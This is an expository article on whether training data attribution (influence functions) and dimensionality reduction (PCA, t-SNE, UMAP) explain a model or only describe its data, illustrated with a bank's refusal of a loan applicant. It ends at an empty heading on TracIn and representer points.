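# Retrieving influential training examples and reducing data dimensionality: exploring a dataset or explaining a model

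## The two kinds of method and what an explanation is

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers collect a dataset, run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, then apply the model to new cases. Many models contain so many of these numbers that nobody can tell from them why the model made a decision. The field that tries to make such models understandable to people is called interpretability or explainable AI. Some researchers distinguish between the two terms, but many use them interchangeably, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues do in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how the field tests its own methods.

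Training data attribution and dimensionality reduction are borderline members of this field. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, and usually produces a short list of the examples that mattered most for one output. Dimensionality reduction represents data with many variables using only a few (two, if the aim is a picture) while keeping some chosen structure, such as which points lie close together. Both show data to a person. Researchers disagree on whether they also explain a model, partly because they define the terms differently and partly because they disagree about facts that experiments can check.

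### Four things to ask about

Lending is a convenient example because the law already requires explanations. A US lender that declines an application must give clear reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022).

Suppose, then, that a bank keeps a table of 50,000 past loans. Each row is one loan and each column one fact about it: the amount, the borrower's income, the length of the credit history, home ownership and so on, into the hundreds. A last column records whether the borrower repaid. From this table the bank trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to estimate the probability that a new borrower will default, and it refuses anyone above 23%. An applicant called Bob asks for $28,000, and the classifier puts him over the line. (The threshold and the amount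 come from a simulated lender in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020).)

We can ask about four different things. The first is the dataset, and whether its 50,000 rows contain errors, odd groups, or gaps such as a near-absence of self-employed borrowers. Answering that is dataset exploration, which may or may not involve a trained model. The second is the training that turned the rows into a classifier, including which rows shaped the classifier and how it would differ without them. The third is the trained model in general, for instance which columns it relies on across all applicants. The fourth is a single output, in this case Bob's refusal. An explanation of an output is an account, in terms a person can understand, of why a particular model gave that output.

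Which of these matters depends on who wants the explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IBM's explainability toolkit, gives the example of three people with different questions about a lending model. A loan officer wants to check a recommendation against similar past borrowers. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned him down and which factors he could change. A bank executive wants assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable overall.

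People can easily mistake a pattern in the dataset for an explanation of the model. Even if the table shows that borrowers with short credit histories default more often, and Bob has a short credit history, the classifier may not have refused him for that reason. It may not have used that column, or it may have learned something else that correlates with it.

### Three results for one refused loan

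Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The parts are pixels for an image, words for a text, and the columns of his application for Bob. The loan amount might rank first, followed by income, and a few columns might count in his favour. In the simulated lender's case, SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, ranked the loan amount first for the $28,000 refusal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* also points out that the applicant cannot tell from such a ranking what would have had to be different for the bank to say yes. The scores are still about the classifier, because the method measures how the existing model's output depends on the input. A different classifier could produce different scores for the same application.

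Training data attribution takes a query, here Bob's application together with the refusal, and returns a list of past loans. Loans that pushed Bob's estimated risk up are at one end, and loans that pulled it down are at the other. A high place on the list is a claim that the estimate for Bob would have been noticeably different if the bank had trained its classifier without that loan. *Influential Instances*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, introduces the idea with a survey. Someone asks ten people on the street what they earn, averages the answers, then recomputes the average ten times, leaving out a different person each time. The person whose absence changes the average most is the most influential.

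Doing the same with a model means retraining it once for every example. The chapter calculates that this would take almost three years for 1,000 examples if each training run took a day. Influence functions are formulas that avoid this retraining by estimating how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Whether exact or estimated, the result concerns the second of the four things above. The chapter describes the approach as treating the model as a function of its training data rather than as fixed. It also notes a practical weakness, which is that a reader learns very little from a table of ten influential rows with many columns each. Bob's loan officer would learn more from a description of what those rows have in common, such as large loans to people with short credit histories.

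To draw the two-dimensional map, a method such as principal component analysis or t-SNE gives each of the 50,000 applications a pair of coordinates that preserve some of the structure among the hundreds of columns. The bank can colour the points by whether the borrower repaid and mark where Bob falls. He might be at the edge of a cluster with many defaults, or in a sparse area where the bank has little experience to go on. Either would be useful to know, but if the bank draws the map from the raw columns, the map doesn't depend on the classifier. Every point would be in the same place if the bank replaced the classifier or had never trained one.

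### Other ways to explain by example

A list of influential loans is easy to confuse with other example-based explanations, since all of them can show the loan officer a few rows from the same table. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey these explanations in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. Similar examples are the past loans nearest to Bob's. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a follow-up on the IBM toolkit, describes a demonstration that shows a loan officer such customers, with their matching values highlighted and their repayment outcomes alongside. Nearness can be measured on the raw columns, without using the classifier, or on the model's internal numbers. The classifier may judge a similar example differently from Bob, as *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explanations aimed at lay users, notes. It must judge a counterfactual example differently, so a counterfactual for Bob is a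 case close to his that the classifier would approve, either a real past application or an invented one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives a typical example, in which Mr. Smith would have received the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more. Prototypes are rows that represent the whole dataset or a class within it, such as a typical defaulted loan, and most methods pick them without consulting the model. Influential examples differ from all of these because they are selected by their effect on training. An influential loan need not resemble Bob's, and it need not be an outlier either, since an outlier is merely far from the other data and may have left the model almost unchanged. Like a counterfactual, influence involves a "what if" question, but the question is about changing the training set rather than the application.

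### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Bob's question calls for a local explanation, which concerns a single prediction, and the executive's calls for a global explanation, which describes the behaviour of the whole model. The column scores for Bob's application are local, while a finding that the classifier weighs the loan amount heavily for nearly everyone is global. Influential examples can be either, because one can look for the loans that most affected Bob's refusal or those that most affected the classifier's predictions overall.

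The word "global" can be misleading, though, because a description of a whole dataset is not necessarily a global explanation of a model. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes global methods as those that "focus on datasets", presumably meaning a model's behaviour across a dataset. A map of 50,000 applications also covers a whole dataset, but it may contain nothing about any model's behaviour.

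In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a second distinction, between two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. They think conflating the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning, which may have legal consequences.

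They also construct an imaginary system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system will do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

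A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. Suppose a clerical error in the bank's table marked many retired borrowers as defaulters, and the classifier learned to refuse retired people. A faithful explanation of such a refusal would cite retirement, and the loan officer might well assume the explanation tool was broken. Nauta and colleagues, who gather several earlier warnings about this problem, stress that visual inspection cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method. They therefore score faithfulness and plausibility separately, calling them correctness and coherence.

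Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Researchers can't directly observe a model's decision process in the relevant sense, so they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict, since any explanation simpler than the model has to lose something.

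That question takes a different form for each of Bob's three results. Column scores are faithful to the extent that the classifier depended on those columns. An influence list is a claim about training, so it is faithful to the extent that those loans shaped the output. Their resemblance to Bob's loan makes the list plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. A map of the raw columns has no model to be faithful to, though it can still mislead readers about the applications, because two dimensions cannot hold all the information in hundreds of columns.

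### The dispute

Several authors count results of the second kind as explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines explanation by attribution as finding which features, training samples or parameters contribute most to a model's prediction for an input. By that definition, Bob's influential loans explain his refusal just as his column scores do. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare feature attribution and training data attribution with component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model such as single neurons. They argue that all three attribute the same output to different factors and use much the same techniques, such as removing a column, a training example or a neuron to see what changes.

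Nauta and colleagues list both influential training examples and scatter plots from dimensionality reduction as types of explanation, although the plots they have in mind show a model's internal representations of the data, not the raw columns. Poché and colleagues also accept influential examples as explanations of a model, but they treat explaining a dataset as a separate task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, excludes methods designed for data visualization.

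The same algorithm can be classed as explaining data or as explaining a model. The taxonomy of Arya and colleagues separates these two aims early on. It places ProtoDash, an algorithm that picks representative examples, on the model side when the loan officer wants past borrowers similar to an approved applicant. In the toolkit's code, ProtoDash belongs to the class of "data explainers". Arya and colleagues acknowledge that the two arrangements differ, because the code follows the stages of building a model. Even so, the example makes it hard to separate the two kinds of method by algorithm alone, since what ProtoDash explains seems to depend on its input and on what the user wants to know.

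Five positions have formed around the dispute:

- Both kinds of method describe the data, and a description of the data is not an account of what a particular model did with it.
- Influential training examples do explain an output, because training made the model what it is and those examples are among the causes of its behaviour.
- A map explains something about a model when researchers draw it from the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.
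- Understanding the dataset is itself part of interpretability, since a model's behaviour derives in large part from the data behind it.
- The label matters less than whether the result helps someone to find an error, repair a model or make a better decision.

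## The view that these methods describe the data, not the model

The argument for excluding both kinds of method from interpretability starts from Nauta and colleagues' definition of an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of aspects of the "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior of a machine learning model". Reasoning is the process by which the model came to a particular decision. Functioning is its internal workings and data structures. Behaviour is how the model operates overall, which an outsider can study from inputs and outputs alone. The definition is fairly broad, since an explanation needs only one of the three, but all three are properties of a model rather than of its training data, such as the bank's table of loans.

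They make the same point in their notation, writing $f$ for the predictive model, $x$ for an input and $e$ for the explanation method, so that a local explanation is $e(f(x))$ and a global one is $e(f)$. A map of the raw loan table $X$ would be $e(X)$, which does not include $f$. They took inspiration for the definition from a 2004 paper in which van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso described an AI system for small-unit tactics and coined the term "explainable AI". The ideal in that paper was a chain of reasoning from the user's order, through the system's knowledge and inference, to what the system did.

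Nauta and colleagues derived a rule for their review from the definition. They wanted papers about methods for explaining a machine-learning model, so they excluded papers that "only explain the *data*" and not how a predictive model does something. Because of the word "only", a paper that explains both can stay.

They searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606. They removed workshop abstracts, demonstrations, tutorials and similar companion papers, which left 494, and then applied the inclusion rule, which left 361. Of these, 312 introduced a new method. The rule removed 133 papers, but at most that many explained data alone, because it also removed papers that use "explain" or "interpret" in an unrelated sense. Two reviewers checked 81 of the papers and agreed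 on 68 (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.625). The first reviewer had been unsure about most of the 81, so agreement across the whole set was probably higher.

These figures are evidence that a team can apply the rule, not that the field accepts it. A title search would also have missed much of the work on dimensionality reduction. For instance, the 2008 paper by van der Maaten and Hinton that introduced t-SNE has "visualizing" in its title but none of the three search terms.

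In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo excluded methods whose inventors did not design them to produce explanations, even if the methods can make a model more transparent. Their examples were data visualization and feature selection, which means choosing a subset of the columns for a model to use. They accepted that such methods can give researchers deeper insight into models. Their test is what a method is for, while Nauta and colleagues ask what its result is about. Purpose seems the weaker test, because the inventor's intention doesn't settle what a result is about. Influence functions, for example, were a classic technique in statistics before anyone applied them to modern classifiers.

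*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review that draws on 362 publications about evaluating explanations, uses the word "explanandum" for the thing to be explained and describes it as "usually a model or a model's decision". The word "usually" allows for exceptions, but the review also says that an explanation gives its user information about the model's inner workings, and a map of the raw data contains no such information.

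Being strict about what counts as an explanation also matters in practice. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research finding that people trust a prediction more readily when an explanation comes with it, often without examining the explanation carefully. If the bank gives its loan officer a map of past loans and calls it an explanation of Bob's refusal, the officer may trust the refusal more because of a map that would have looked the same if the classifier had approved him.

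### How the maps work

Whether that last claim is right depends on how the methods compute their results. Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the simplest. The analyst subtracts from each column its own mean, and often also divides by the column's standard deviation so that the choice of units doesn't matter. She then computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a square table that records how much each column varies and how strongly each pair of columns varies together. PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out:

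$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \; w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each column, whose squares add up to 1, and $w^\top \Sigma\, w$ is the variance of the points along that direction. The solution is the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. The second direction solves the same problem but must be at right angles to the first. Each of a loan's two map coordinates is a weighted sum of its columns, using one of the two lists of weights. The bank can see from the weights which columns make up each axis. It can also place Bob, who is not one of the 50,000 past borrowers, on the map by applying the same weights to his application.

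PCA can only draw straight axes through the data. t-SNE gives up on axes and tries to keep neighbours together. For each loan $i$ it converts distances into the probability that $i$ would pick loan $j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose a loan has just two others in the table, one at distance 1 and one at distance 2. With a width of 1, their probabilities are about 82% and 18%, and with a width of 2 they are about 59% and 41%. The analyst sets the widths indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The program then finds a width for each point that matches the perplexity, narrow where points are crowded and wide where they are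 sparse.

Since $i$ may be a likelier neighbour for $j$ than $j$ is for $i$, t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $N$, which gives one value for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2N$. It then places every loan on a plane at a starting position $y_i$, often at random, and computes a matching set of probabilities for the map:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$$

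This curve falls off more slowly than the one for the original data, which leaves room on the plane for points that are moderately far apart. Finally, the program moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The measure penalizes separating near neighbours more than placing distant points close together. A pair with $p = 0.1$ that the map places so far apart that $q = 0.01$ adds about 0.23 to the total. A pair with $p = 0.01$ that the map places too close, at $q = 0.1$, contributes about −0.02. (Single terms can be negative, although the whole sum can't.) The measure penalizes this second error only indirectly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and other pairs then get less. t-SNE therefore prioritizes keeping near neighbours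 near, and long distances on the map are much less reliable. Basic t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new point, so the bank would have to include Bob's application in the run.

UMAP is a newer method with a similar aim. It links each loan to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default in the standard software. The link to the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and the other weights fall with distance at a rate that depends on how crowded the region is. UMAP merges the weights that two loans give each other into one, then arranges the points on a plane so that the closeness of each pair matches its weight. It does this by minimising a cross-entropy, which penalises linked pairs that are far apart and unlinked pairs that are close together.

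These calculations use the values in the columns, the positions on the map and a few settings. They do not use the classifier's parameters or predictions, and they use the column that records repayment only if the bank chooses to include it. PCA is itself a trained model in a loose sense, because it learns its weights from data. But the question is about the decisions of a different model, the one that refused Bob.

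### Nearest neighbours

The same holds for retrieving similar loans by comparing raw columns. The bank rescales the columns and computes the distance from Bob's application to each of the 50,000 past loans, commonly the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). It then returns the five closest loans.

Suppose the bank trains two classifiers on the same rows, and one refuses Bob while the other approves him. The retrieval returns the same five loans for both. If those loans were the reason for the refusal, they would also have to be the reason for the approval. This is perhaps the clearest form of the argument for exclusion, because it holds even though the five loans may look convincing. They resemble Bob's in amount, income and credit history, and if most of those borrowers defaulted, a loan officer will naturally think that the classifier used the same pattern.

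Despite its stated criteria, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* includes a method of this type. Neighbourhood-Based Explanations presents the training entries most similar to a new input, measuring similarity by Euclidean distance over all the input features. The review lists it as model-agnostic, meaning that it can be applied to any model because it ignores the model's internal components. Model-agnostic methods normally still query the model for its predictions, but ranking entries by the distance between inputs doesn't require a model.

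The exception is a classifier that finds the nearest past cases and takes a vote. If the bank uses one, and the retrieval uses the same distance measure and number of neighbours, then the five loans produced the decision. But the loan officer can only know this if somebody tells her how the classifier works, because the list would be the same for a neural network, which doesn't decide by a vote among those loans.

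### A map that keeps 99% of the variance and loses the label

A good classifier and a good map sometimes pick up the same structure, but they don't have to. A defender of maps might expect them to match because both come from the same data, but a small example shows how they can differ.

Take a table with two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are statistically independent and symmetric around zero. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Borrowers repay if $x_2$ is positive and default if it is negative, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. The covariance matrix is

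$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the variance along a direction with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Because the squared weights must add up to 1, the maximum is at $w = (1, 0)$. The first principal component is just $x_1$, and it keeps $100/101$ of the total variance, or about 99%. By the usual measure that is an excellent summary. But $x_1$ is independent of the label, so anyone who looks at the points along this component will find repaid and defaulted loans mixed half and half everywhere. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly relies only on $x_2$, and the summary has thrown $x_2$ away.

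If the rule changes so that borrowers repay when $x_1$ is positive, the two columns still contain the same numbers, so PCA returns the same component. But the loans now split cleanly at zero, and a classifier that learns the new rule relies on the column that PCA kept. The component is ideal for understanding this classifier, although it was useless for understanding the previous one, and we can't tell from the component which case we are in.

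The example is unfair to PCA in two ways. First, it has only two columns, so a two-dimensional map would keep everything, including $x_2$. The problem returns in a table with hundreds of columns if two high-variance directions fill the map and the column that decides the label has less variance. Second, the analyst could have standardised the columns. Every direction would then have a variance of 1, which removes the bias towards $x_1$ but still doesn't make PCA favour $x_2$.

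The problem is milder for methods that use distances. The average squared distance between two random rows is 202, of which $x_1$ contributes 200. With 50,000 rows and only two columns, a loan's closest neighbours will be close on both, so t-SNE, UMAP or a retrieval of similar loans would mostly group loans with the same label. With few rows, or with many irrelevant columns, the neighbours may match on every column except the one that matters for the label.

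Linear discriminant analysis also uses the labels. It looks for the direction that best separates labelled groups relative to the spread within each group, and in the original example it would return $x_2$. Vilone and Longo's list of explanation methods includes a tool based on it, iVisClassifier, which reduces the dimensions of the input data and draws heat-maps of the distances between cluster centres. But the labels in the example record whether borrowers repaid. If the bank's classifier had trained badly and relied on $x_1$, discriminant analysis of those labels would still return $x_2$, and the loan officer would be wrong about the classifier despite having learned something true about borrowers.

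Replacing the repayment labels with the classifier's own decisions makes the result depend on what the classifier does. Similarly, if the bank takes a map of the raw columns and colours each loan by whether the classifier would approve it, the colours give information about the classifier's behaviour, although the positions still do not. A reader who sees a patch of refusals in one corner has learned something about the model and could check it by looking up the loans there. The exclusion therefore applies only to a map that contains no information about the model, and such information is easy to add.

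### Model dependence

The general argument behind these examples is that any explanation of a model must be model-dependent, meaning that it changes when someone trains a different model on the same data. If a result is the same for every model the bank could have trained, it is compatible with a classifier that refuses Bob and one that approves him, and with a classifier that relies on credit history and one that ignores it. Someone who sees the result can't rule out any of these models, and so learns nothing about the one the bank uses.

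The requirement is that the result change for at least some models that behave differently. It can't demand a different result for every change of model, because two models may differ internally and still give the same outputs for all inputs. Some researchers want the explanations to stay the same in that case, a demand that Nauta and colleagues list as "implementation invariance" for methods that observe only inputs and outputs. The change in the result also has to come from the model. Two runs of t-SNE on the same table can produce different maps because the points started from different random positions, which is unrelated to any classifier.

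Researchers already have a test for whether an explanation depends on the model, the "model parameter randomization check", which Nauta and colleagues credit to Adebayo and colleagues. The tester scrambles the model's internal numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't depend on the model and so can't be a correct account of the model's reasoning. A map of the raw columns would fail this check because it doesn't use the model.

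Methods that everybody classes as explanations can also do badly on model dependence. Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in any picture. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well think it shows why the classifier answered "bird". A feature attribution method that ignores the model would fail the standard of model dependence for the same reason as a data-side method, so the standard was not invented to exclude data-side methods.

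Passing this test, however, proves little. Nauta and colleagues describe sensitivity to the model's parameters as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness. Test accuracy, the share of held-out cases that a model gets right, is sensitive in this way. If the bank replaces its classifier, the accuracy will probably change, say from 91% to 88%. That figure is useful to the bank executive, but it doesn't explain why the classifier refused Bob. Similarly, a program could use the classifier's parameters to seed a random number generator that picks five past loans. A different classifier would yield a different five, but the loans would not explain either classifier's decisions.

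So a method must depend on the model to explain it, but that dependence isn't enough to make its output an explanation. This rules out PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and nearest-neighbour retrieval when they run on raw columns alone. Lists of influential training examples meet the requirement, at least by definition, because influence scores estimate changes in a particular model's output.

### What the exclusion covers

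There is a different, reasonable argument for excluding influential examples as well. Once training has finished, the bank could delete all 50,000 rows and the classifier would still refuse Bob. (The classifier that votes among past cases is again an exception, because it has to keep them.) The classifier computes the refusal entirely from his application and its own parameters. On this view, the influential loans are part of the classifier's history rather than part of the decision. A list of them also doesn't show which columns of Bob's application the classifier relied on, how it combined them, or whether a smaller loan would have changed the result.

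Nauta and colleagues do not take this view. They left papers that only explain the data out of their review, but they count lists of training data and the outputs of data-mapping algorithms as explanations. Their table of fourteen types of explanation puts influential training instances under "Prototypes", with representative examples, parts of examples and nearest neighbours. It puts plots of a model's representations, including cluster analysis and PCA, under "Representation Visualization".

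This probably isn't a contradiction, because Nauta and colleagues sorted explanations by the format of the output and deliberately disregarded how a method constructs it. The table lists the forms an explanation can take once a paper has passed the rule that a model must be the thing explained. Training rows and scatter plots are both acceptable forms, but whether a given list or plot qualifies depends on what it is about. The same PCA code can produce a qualifying plot from a network's activations but not from the raw loan table. Nearest neighbours are harder to place because the table doesn't show whether the distances between cases come from the raw inputs or from inside the model, which on the argument above determines whether they qualify.

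The exclusion therefore removes only analyses that involve no predictive model: maps and clusters of raw columns, neighbours by raw distance, and representative rows that an algorithm picks without using a model. It doesn't remove training data attribution, which the position also needs to exclude. Excluding it would require a narrower definition, most obviously one that keeps "reasoning" and drops "functioning" and "behavior", so that only an account of how the model reached a particular decision counts. That definition would be coherent and might suit Bob, but it would also exclude much of what researchers already call explanation, including the executive's finding about which columns the classifier relies on across all applicants. Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced a method, 30% addressed global questions of that kind about some property of a model.

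## The view that influential training examples explain a model's output

People who accept influential examples as explanations have in mind that different training data could have led to a different output. The trained classifier no longer needs the bank's past loans, but if the bank had deleted some of them before training, it would have a different classifier, which might have approved Bob. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observed that most attempts to explain a prediction took the model as fixed and focused on how it got from the input to the output. They wanted to explain where the model came from, so they traced predictions back through training to the data from which its parameters derive.

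They made this precise by asking how the prediction would change if one training example had been missing or slightly different. To answer this without retraining the model for each example, they used an approximation from statistics.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

Statisticians in the 1970s worried that one odd observation could distort an estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what he called essentially the first derivative of an estimator, or how fast the estimate changes as an observation gains a little weight. He used it to examine the robustness of several estimators, including trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values before averaging. Others studied how deleting or reweighting a single case changes a regression. Cook (1986) described attempts to base those diagnostics on Hampel's curve, but suspected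 that the curve was more of a hindrance than a help for his own purposes. The datasets were small, and Koh and Liang cite a 1980 example with 24 rows and 10 parameters.

The formula that Koh and Liang took from this work needs only calculus. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, each an input with its correct answer, and let $\theta$ be the model's parameters. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how wrong the model is on example $z$. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss:

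$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Since $z$ already has a weight of $1/n$, setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes it. At the new minimum the slope must be zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the parameters have moved only by a small amount $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$, and we can approximate the slopes near $\hat\theta$ by straight lines:

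$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta \approx 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was the original minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, so we can drop it. What remains is $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, and therefore

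$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This gives the change in the parameters. To get the change in the loss on a query $z_q$, we multiply by how strongly that loss responds to the parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_q) = -\nabla L(z_q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ then changes the query's loss by about $-\mathcal{I}(z, z_q)/n$. Read from right to left, the formula implies that an example matters if its own loss has a large gradient with respect to the parameters, if moving the parameters in that direction raises the loss on the other examples only slightly, and if the query's loss is sensitive to the resulting movement.

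The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, which is false for most neural networks. Where a network has not settled at a minimum, Koh and Liang add a damping term that makes the approximated loss bowl-shaped again. The Hessian has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so they avoid building it. Instead, they approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_q, \hat\theta)$ once for each query, using a method that only needs products of the Hessian with a vector, and then combine the result with the gradient of each training example. For Bob, the bank would do one slow calculation and 50,000 quick ones. Later experiments disagree on how well the estimates match real retraining.

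### Four numbers

Suppose a model is trained on four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and predicts their mean, 4, for every query. The mean is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $L(z, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. The gradient of this loss is $\theta - z$ and the Hessian is 1, so the parameter influence of the 10 is $-(4 - 10) = 6$. By this estimate, removing the 10 should change the output by $-6/4 = -1.5$, from 4 to 2.5, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is actually 2.

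The formula underestimates the change because it approximates a curve with a straight line. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10, the exact output is $(4 + 10\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, which has a slope of 6 at $\epsilon = 0$ and gets steeper as $\epsilon$ decreases. The error is large here because removing the 10 removes a quarter of the data. For a mean, the predicted change is always $(n-1)/n$ of the real one, which is 75% with four rows and 99.998% with 50,000.

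For the same four numbers, a model that predicts the median outputs 2.5. The formula does not apply here because the median minimizes absolute error, a loss with no useful second derivative. But refitting the model is easy, and without the 10 it predicts 2.

| Number removed | Mean, by the formula | Mean, refitted | Median, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 3 |
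| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

For the mean, the 10 is the most influential example. For the median, all four numbers tie, since removing any of them moves the output by 0.5. If we replaced the 10 with 1,000, the mean would jump to 251.5 and the median would stay at 2.5, which is the kind of robustness that interested Hampel. The 10 is an outlier in both cases, but its influence depends on the model as well as the data. A map of the raw columns or a search for similar rows doesn't depend on the model.

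Whether a training example is helpful or harmful also depends on the query. Suppose the mean model predicts 4 for two cases, whose correct answers are 1 and 12. Removing the 10 from the training data lowers the loss on the first case from 4.5 to 0.5, so the 10 was harmful for that case. It was helpful for the second, where removing it raises the loss from 32 to 50.

This is a problem in Bob's case. Nobody knows whether he would have repaid, so there is no correct answer to compute a loss from. A natural solution is to measure the effect on the model's output instead. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for text classifiers, defining scores so that a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without that training example. For Bob, a positive score for a past loan would mean that training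 on that loan made the classifier more confident in refusing him, whether or not the refusal was right.

### Two image classifiers with the same answer

Koh and Liang compared two models that gave the same output, so a difference in output could not account for a difference in explanation, as it could with the mean and the median. They took 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained two classifiers to tell them apart. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares a new picture with training pictures and gives less weight to those whose pixels differ more. The other was Inception v3, a pretrained deep neural network, of which they trained only the top layer. They then chose a test picture of a fish that both models classified correctly and computed the influence of every training picture.

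For the support vector machine, a training picture's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test picture, and distant pictures had almost none. Nearby pictures of fish mostly helped, and nearby pictures of dogs mostly hurt. Influence in the Inception network was much less related to pixel distance. The network's two most helpful pictures shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the support vector machine's two resembled the test picture only superficially. Some of the network's most helpful pictures were of dogs.

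A search for the nearest pictures by pixel distance would have returned the same list for both models. That list would have been roughly right for the support vector machine, which works somewhat like a vote among neighbours, but wrong for the network. The influence scores reflected this difference even though the models' outputs agreed. The comparison is still only an illustration, since it shows one test picture in detail. It also covers only a small part of the network's training, because the 1,800 pictures shaped only the top layer and the scores don't measure the influence of the much larger training run that produced the rest.

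Koh and Liang also used a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s to examine why similarity fails as a substitute for influence. Without the Hessian in the influence formula, every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appears to hurt. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images turn out to be 7s. They differ so much from the test image, by the model's measure, that training on them makes it less likely to answer "7". A loan officer could make the same mistake by assuming that past defaults always count against Bob and past repayments always count in his favour.

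### TracIn and representer points

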